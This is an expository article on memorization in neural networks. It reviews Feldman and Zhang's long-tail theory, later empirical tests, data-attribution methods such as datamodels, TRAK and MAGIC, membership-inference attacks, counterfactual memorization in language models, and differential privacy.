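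The reply is reasonable, but counting pairs understates how much of the benefit comes from near-duplicates. If a fifth of the CIFAR-100 pairs had an average influence of 0.5, they would account for about 100 of the 238 correct answers lost in the removal check. Becker and colleagues provide separate evidence that duplicates contribute: when they trained networks with a penalty that suppresses memorization, accuracy fell less on ciFAIR-100 than on CIFAR-100. Repeating the removal check on ciFAIR-100 would show how much of the 2.4-point loss remains without duplicates.

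### Memorized pictures with no match

The reviewer was right that any one rare picture is unlikely to have a match in the test set. This also helps explain why at most 1,015 of the 18,099 memorized CIFAR-100 pictures, fewer than 6%, appear in a pair. The others may be useless, or the test set may be too small to show how they help.

A subpopulation with a frequency of 1 in 50,000 contributes an average of one picture to the training set. The test set is a fifth of the size, so it contains an average of 0.2 pictures from this subpopulation, and the chance that it contains any is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. About four in five of the training pictures worth memorizing would therefore have no test picture that they could help the model classify. If all the pairs came from subpopulations of this frequency, 1,015 visible cases would imply about 5,600 useful ones, or nearly a third of the memorized pictures.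 On ImageNet, the test set of 50,000 pictures is only about 4% of the size of the training set, so the chance of a match is also about 4%.

This calculation is rough. It leaves out influences below 0.15, and including them would raise the estimate. It also counts near-duplicates as members of natural subpopulations, which inflates the estimate. Still, it shows that the low proportion of matched pictures is compatible with the theory. That proportion is equally compatible with most memorized labels being useless, which the theory allows. Running the released models on a much larger set of new pictures would narrow the range.

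### Useful labels and useless ones

The experiments show that networks memorize many labels and that some of these labels improve accuracy on particular test pictures. The theory also holds that an algorithm cannot get this benefit without memorizing useless labels too. Feldman and Zhang did not test this claim. They compared networks trained on different sets of examples, but did not look for an algorithm that fits an unusual picture, such as an owl in flight, without also fitting a mislabeled picture of a cat. Nor did they show that any such algorithm would lose accuracy.

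The highly memorized pictures include both unusual examples and errors, but this shows only that standard training fits both. The claim that every accurate algorithm must do so still depends on Feldman's mathematical model, in which a singleton has no features that could mark it as an error. Feldman and Zhang write that the theory and experiments together provide the "first rigorous and compelling explanation" for the memorization of seemingly useless labels. The experiments give direct evidence for this explanation when the labels are in fact useful. The explanation is also plausible for labels that really are useless, but there it depends on how well the model describes real pictures.

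### Later tests

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, applied the removal test to language. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, whether one sentence followed from another, and which topic a question belonged to. They estimated each example's influence on itself from the model's gradients instead of retraining on subsets. Removing the 30% most memorized film reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%, and the pattern was the same on the other two tasks.

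Zheng and Jiang also measured how atypical the memorized reviews were, whereas Feldman and Zhang had judged atypicality only by eye. In the most memorized tenth of the negative reviews, an average of 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in all negative reviews. But Zheng and Jiang did not look for matching test examples, so their removal results have the same limitation as those on ImageNet, since a mixed review can be hard and informative without belonging to a rare group.

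In the digit-adding experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the memorizing networks that processed each image separately had test losses of 0.14 to 0.18 on sums with two characters seen only once in training. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the test losses were 0.64 to 2.87, even though training losses stayed below 0.06. So a small failure to fit the training data went with a large loss on rare combinations, although such a strong penalty may also have harmed the networks in other ways. The test sums reused the character images from training, so this experiment does not show that memorizing one image helps with a different image of the same kind. Another experiment tested networks on new images of the digit 9, and test loss fell as the number of 9s in training rose. But the networks saw at least 100 images of 9s in training, while Feldman's argument concerns single examples.

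Kozal and colleagues studied networks that learn CIFAR-100 a few classes at a time and keep a limited store of earlier pictures to retrain on. The networks forgot highly memorized pictures faster than others. Using a proxy for the memorization score that takes less computation, the researchers found that storing highly memorized pictures was worthwhile only when the store was large. With a small store, keeping typical pictures mattered more. This agrees with the theory, in which memorizing rare examples helps once a network has enough data to handle the common ones.

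Becker and colleagues penalize a network when a classifier can predict random labels from its representations, which pushes the network to discard the details that identify individual pictures. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. When they trained on parts of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if the part was large. In a version of ImageNet with few pictures for some classes, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 pictures. They conclude that memorization helps when data is sparse and can hurt when it is plentiful.

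The theory predicts the dependence on sparse data. The improvement on the full ImageNet does not contradict the theory, which concerns algorithms close to the best achievable accuracy, because a network that starts at 67% is well short of that. The CIFAR-100 result is harder to interpret because training accuracy did not change. The networks still fitted the labels they could not have inferred, so the penalty did not reduce label memorization in Feldman's sense.

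Feldman and Zhang's scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with the accuracy of random-label predictions for each picture, which Becker and colleagues explain with the same distinction. They argue that the score measures generalization, meaning whether a network can infer a picture's label from the rest of the data, while random-label accuracy measures memorization whether or not it is useful. Noise does not explain the low correlation, since repeated estimates of random-label accuracy had a correlation of about 0.9 with each other. Becker and colleagues see the result as support for their view that less memorization does not automatically mean better generalization.

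They are right that the score depends on the rest of the data, but testing the theory requires a measure that does, because the theory concerns labels that a network could not have inferred from the other examples. A classifier may be able to learn a random label for an image of an ordinary owl whose real label was predictable, so the low correlation is not evidence against the long-tail theory. The measures also came from different networks, but this probably does not explain the low correlation, because Feldman and Zhang's scores agree closely across architectures. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses the published CIFAR-100 scores to validate a measure computed from a single network's outputs and describes the two as measuring related quantities.

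## Later use in training-data attribution and privacy research

Feldman and Zhang compared models trained with and without an example. Researchers in training-data attribution make the same comparison to trace predictions back to training examples, and privacy researchers use it to find out how much a model reveals about its training data.

### Datamodels

Feldman and Zhang estimated the effect of one training example at a time. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, tried to predict a network's output on a given picture from the whole list of its training examples. They trained many networks on random subsets of the data and recorded each one's output on that picture. They then fitted a linear regression:

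predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if training picture i was in the subset and 0 otherwise, and θᵢ is the regression weight for picture i. The fitted formula is the datamodel for that one target picture. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on half-size subsets. Each network took 17 seconds to train, for a total of about 1,400 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of the time Feldman and Zhang needed for 4,000 much larger networks.

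With half-size subsets, Feldman and Zhang's influences are themselves a kind of datamodel. Ilyas and colleagues prove a lemma about the case where the output is simply right or wrong, and the regression codes presence as 1 and absence as −1. As the number of trained networks grows,

(1 + 2/n) × w_OLS − ½ × w_infl → 0

where w_OLS is the list of ordinary least-squares weights and w_infl is the list of subsampled influences. In random half-size subsets, the presence of one picture is almost independent of the presence of any other. The regression therefore has no overlapping effects to separate, and each weight depends only on the difference between two averages. The factor of ½ is there because absence and presence are two units apart. The flying owl's influence of 0.40 on a similar test photograph, for example, becomes a weight of 0.20. (The exact factor in front of w_OLS should be n/(n −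 1), because the proof slightly miscounts how often two pictures appear together. With 50,000 pictures, either factor is practically 1.)

Ilyas and colleagues then tested how well different weights predicted the outputs of CIFAR-10 networks trained on new subsets:

| Weights | Networks trained | Output | Rank correlation with actual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampled influences | 25,000 | Right or wrong | 0.028 |
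| Subsampled influences | 100,000 | Right or wrong | 0.053 |
| Differences of averages | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 |
| Sparse regression | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 |

The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. It carries more information than whether the answer was right because it also reflects how close the decision was. Sparse regression penalizes large weights in a way that sets many of them to exactly zero.

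Feldman and Zhang used subsampled influences to find a few large influences, and the low correlations do not undermine that use. With 25,000 networks, each estimate has a standard error of at most about 0.006, so an influence of 0.15 is easy to distinguish from noise. Predicting the output for a new subset, however, requires adding up thousands of influences, most of them tiny, along with their errors. Over 50,000 pictures, those errors can give the predicted probability a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. With 100,000 networks, the standard deviation can still be 0.35. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that influence estimates are usually used only to find the most influential examples, which takes fewer networks.

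Datamodels also capture the effects of groups, which the influences of individual training images can miss. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images made networks misclassify the test image. The subset size affects which groups the weights reflect. Small subsets often leave out most of a large group, so the weights spread its effect over its members. Large subsets are better for finding the one or two images that an unusual prediction depends on, which supports Feldman and Zhang's choice to train on 70% of the data.

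Ilyas and colleagues also grouped test pictures whose datamodels had similar weights. The tightest clusters looked like subpopulations, with a shared pose or background. This grouping might find the subpopulations that the long-tail theory assumes but nobody can list in advance. However, the researchers judged the clusters by eye, and each one they showed had at least six members, so the method has not been shown to find the singletons on which the theory depends. Datamodels also do not measure memorization, because when the target is a training picture, the regression uses only networks trained without it.

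### Attribution with fewer training runs

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) describe Feldman and Zhang's method and datamodels in *TRAK* as accurate but impractical for large models, because both need thousands of training runs. TRAK needs only a handful. It approximates each trained network by a linear model, compresses that model with random projections, and applies a classical formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression. Park and colleagues found it 100 to 1,000 times faster than comparably accurate methods. They also introduced the linear datamodeling score, which has become a standard test. It is the rank correlation between the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets and the outputs predicted by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset.

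Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, came close to a perfect score on this test. They give every training example a weight, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is absent. They then work backward through every step of a training run to calculate exactly how a small change in each weight would change the final loss on a test example. (The loss is a penalty that grows as the model's confidence in the right answer falls.) They add up these effects to predict the loss if a set of examples were removed. When they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The predictions were less accurate when they removed 20%, because the effects of larger changes do not simply add up.

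MAGIC predicts how a particular network would have turned out if trained on different data with the same starting weights and training order. A subsampled estimate averages over many starting weights and subsets, so it describes what a training algorithm tends to do. Some of the variation between networks comes from chance in training, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the starting weights and training order removes this variation, which makes a near-perfect correlation between predicted and actual results possible.

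For each test picture, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training one network. Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 training runs to cover all 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-100. MAGIC therefore needs only a tiny fraction of the computation that their method does for a single prediction, but covering the whole test set would take the equivalent of 30,000 to 50,000 training runs.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, try to reduce the computation needed for many test examples. One backward pass through training can measure a weighted combination of test examples as easily as a single one, so they choose informative combinations and estimate the individual effects from those. For 500 CIFAR-10 test pictures with 1% of the training data removed, their SPELL method reached a correlation of 0.34 after 50 passes and 0.45 after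 100. Running MAGIC separately for all 500 gave 0.91, so SPELL still loses a lot of accuracy by using fewer passes.

### Comparing attribution scores

These correlations are not enough to conclude that MAGIC has replaced the subsampled estimate. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain why such comparisons can mislead. An influence score depends on the model output being measured, the change made to the training data, and how the model responds to that change. Two scores that differ in any of these can rank examples differently even if both are exact.

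Li and colleagues compared several ways of measuring influence on a simple classifier of clothing pictures, for which they could calculate the influences accurately. Measuring the effect on the loss gave a very different ranking of training examples from measuring the effect on the model's raw score for a class. Removing an example also gave a different ranking from increasing its weight. The effect of a single training step was almost uncorrelated with the effect of training to a new optimum.

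The methods discussed here differ in all three respects:

| Method | Output | Change to the training data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampled influence | Right or wrong | Adding one example to a random subset | Average over many runs |
| Datamodels | Usually the margin | Choosing a different subset | Average over many runs |
| MAGIC | Loss | Slightly changing an example's weight | One fixed run |

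The differences could matter most for memorized examples. A network might fit the flying owl's label just as well if the photograph had 90% of its normal weight. The effect of a small change in weight would then be close to zero, even though a network trained without the photograph would usually misclassify it. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on the loss for test examples, not on memorization, so their results do not show whether it could find the examples Feldman and Zhang were looking for. A fair comparison would have to use the same output, change to the data and kind of training.

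Averaging over runs also hides information. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) give an example in which removing one data point always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but someone who retrains once can count on a gain only from removing the first point. Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish models trained with an example from models trained without it. They took this idea from privacy research.

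### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training set. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's record was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed a likelihood-ratio test for this purpose. It has four steps:

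1. Train many models on random subsets, so that each example is in half of them.
2. For the example in question, record each model's confidence p in the correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the example, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Calculate the same value for the model under attack, and divide its probability density under the "with" distribution by its density under the "without" distribution. A high ratio indicates that the example was in the training set.

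Like Feldman and Zhang, Carlini and colleagues use one pool of models for every example. They credit Feldman and Zhang with showing that some examples affect a model far more than others, and they describe training their pool as a replication of that experiment. But they name a 2019 attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues as the most direct influence on their test, and earlier attacks had already trained substitute models on random subsets.

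A memorization score is a difference between averages over many models, but an attacker usually has only one model to test. An attacker who assumes that any network that classifies the flying owl correctly was trained on it would be right about 95% of the networks that were, but wrong about 15% of those that were not. A high memorization score is therefore not enough to tell with confidence whether a particular model was trained on an example.

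A low memorization score does not rule out a successful membership inference attack. Suppose networks trained on an ordinary photograph of an owl assign the correct label a confidence of about 99.8%, while networks trained without it assign about 98.2%, with little variation within each group. Nearly all the networks label the photograph correctly, so its memorization score is close to zero, but someone could still infer from a single network's confidence whether the photograph was in its training set.

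Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack should be judged by how many members it identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members. A simple attack that treats every example with a low loss as a member was right about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, it was right only 48% of the time, because easy pictures have a low loss whether or not the network trained on them. The likelihood-ratio test avoids this mistake by comparing each picture's loss with the losses for the same picture on networks trained with and without it. When allowed to wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members, it identified 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, while the simple attack identified almost none.

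Average memorization was a poor predictor of privacy risk. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks both fitted all their training labels, but test accuracy was 90% for the CIFAR-10 networks and 65% for the ImageNet networks. The CIFAR-10 networks therefore memorized less on average, yet they were easier to attack at very low false-positive rates.

Researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false-positive rates among those that use only a model's outputs, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026). But it needs changes for language models, because it can miss much of their memorization if it reduces a whole text to a single loss, as Rossi, Aerni and colleagues found in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025). They detected up to 87.5 times as much memorization when they accounted for how the losses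 on different words vary together.

### Counterfactual memorization in language models

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, released in 2021 and published in 2023 by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, extended the memorization score to text. A language model predicts each word or word fragment from the ones before it, so they replaced label accuracy with the share of these predictions that are correct. They trained each model on a random quarter of about two million documents from a collection of either web pages, news articles or Wikipedia articles.

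The aim was to separate memorization of rare details from knowledge of common phrases. A model can complete a stock-market notice it never trained on if it has trained on hundreds from the same template, so such notices scored low. Tables, multilingual pages and texts in capital letters scored highest, followed by reports of particular events. Some of the hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them had not learned them. Among news articles with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.39.

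This makes the score useful for finding rare information but unreliable as a measure of privacy. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested this problem with a dataset of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions, each paired with its original answer and with four copies of that answer in which one word or word fragment was replaced at random. They then fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, including each record in each copy's training data with a probability of one half.

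For each record, they measured self-influence, which is how much training on the record reduced the model's loss on it. They also gave the models the questions and compared the generated answers with the real ones using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1.

| Record | Average self-influence | Average BLEU | Largest influence divided by second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
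| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 | 9.1 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 | 1.3 |

Records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of other records, but the models reproduced their answers about five times as closely. The cause is the same as for the two near-identical photographs of the flying owl. A model trained without one version of an answer had still trained on two of the other four on average, and only one such model in 16 had trained on none of them. Leaving out one version therefore made little difference, while the repetition made the answer easier to reproduce.

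The near-duplicates in this experiment were artificial, and the dataset was small. But Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern of influence among real pictures when they trained 1,000 networks on subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the clearest case, a picture's self-influence was 0.6680, and a near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681. The influences of other examples can therefore reveal near-duplicates that can't be found from self-influence alone.

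A text with a low memorization score may still be extractable. Anyone who can add near-duplicates of a text to the dataset can manipulate its score, lowering it while making the text easier to extract. Machine unlearning tries to remove an example's effect from a trained model without retraining from scratch, and the score indicates how much the model's prediction on that example should change.

### Differential privacy

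Differential privacy limits memorization during training. An algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, usually with a tiny additive term also allowed. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose ε is 1 and networks trained without the flying owl label it correctly 15% of the time. Networks trained with it can then label it correctly at most about 2.72 × 15% = 41% of the time, so its memorization cannot exceed 0.26, compared with 0.80 in ordinary training. The limit hardly affects a typical owl that 98% of networks would label correctly without training on it.

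Differential privacy sets a looser limit on the influence of a group than on that of a single example. Ten similar photographs can together change a probability by a factor of up to e^(10ε), so a private algorithm can still learn a group with many members. If the long-tail theory is right, most of the lost accuracy will be on groups with only one or a few training examples. Where the data describes people, these groups may be the minorities for whom a model already works worst.

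Differential privacy is a much stronger guarantee than a low memorization score. It covers every example in every possible dataset, whereas the scores are averages over random subsets of one dataset and describe only the examples in it. Even if every example in a dataset had a low score, that would not show that the algorithm is differentially private.
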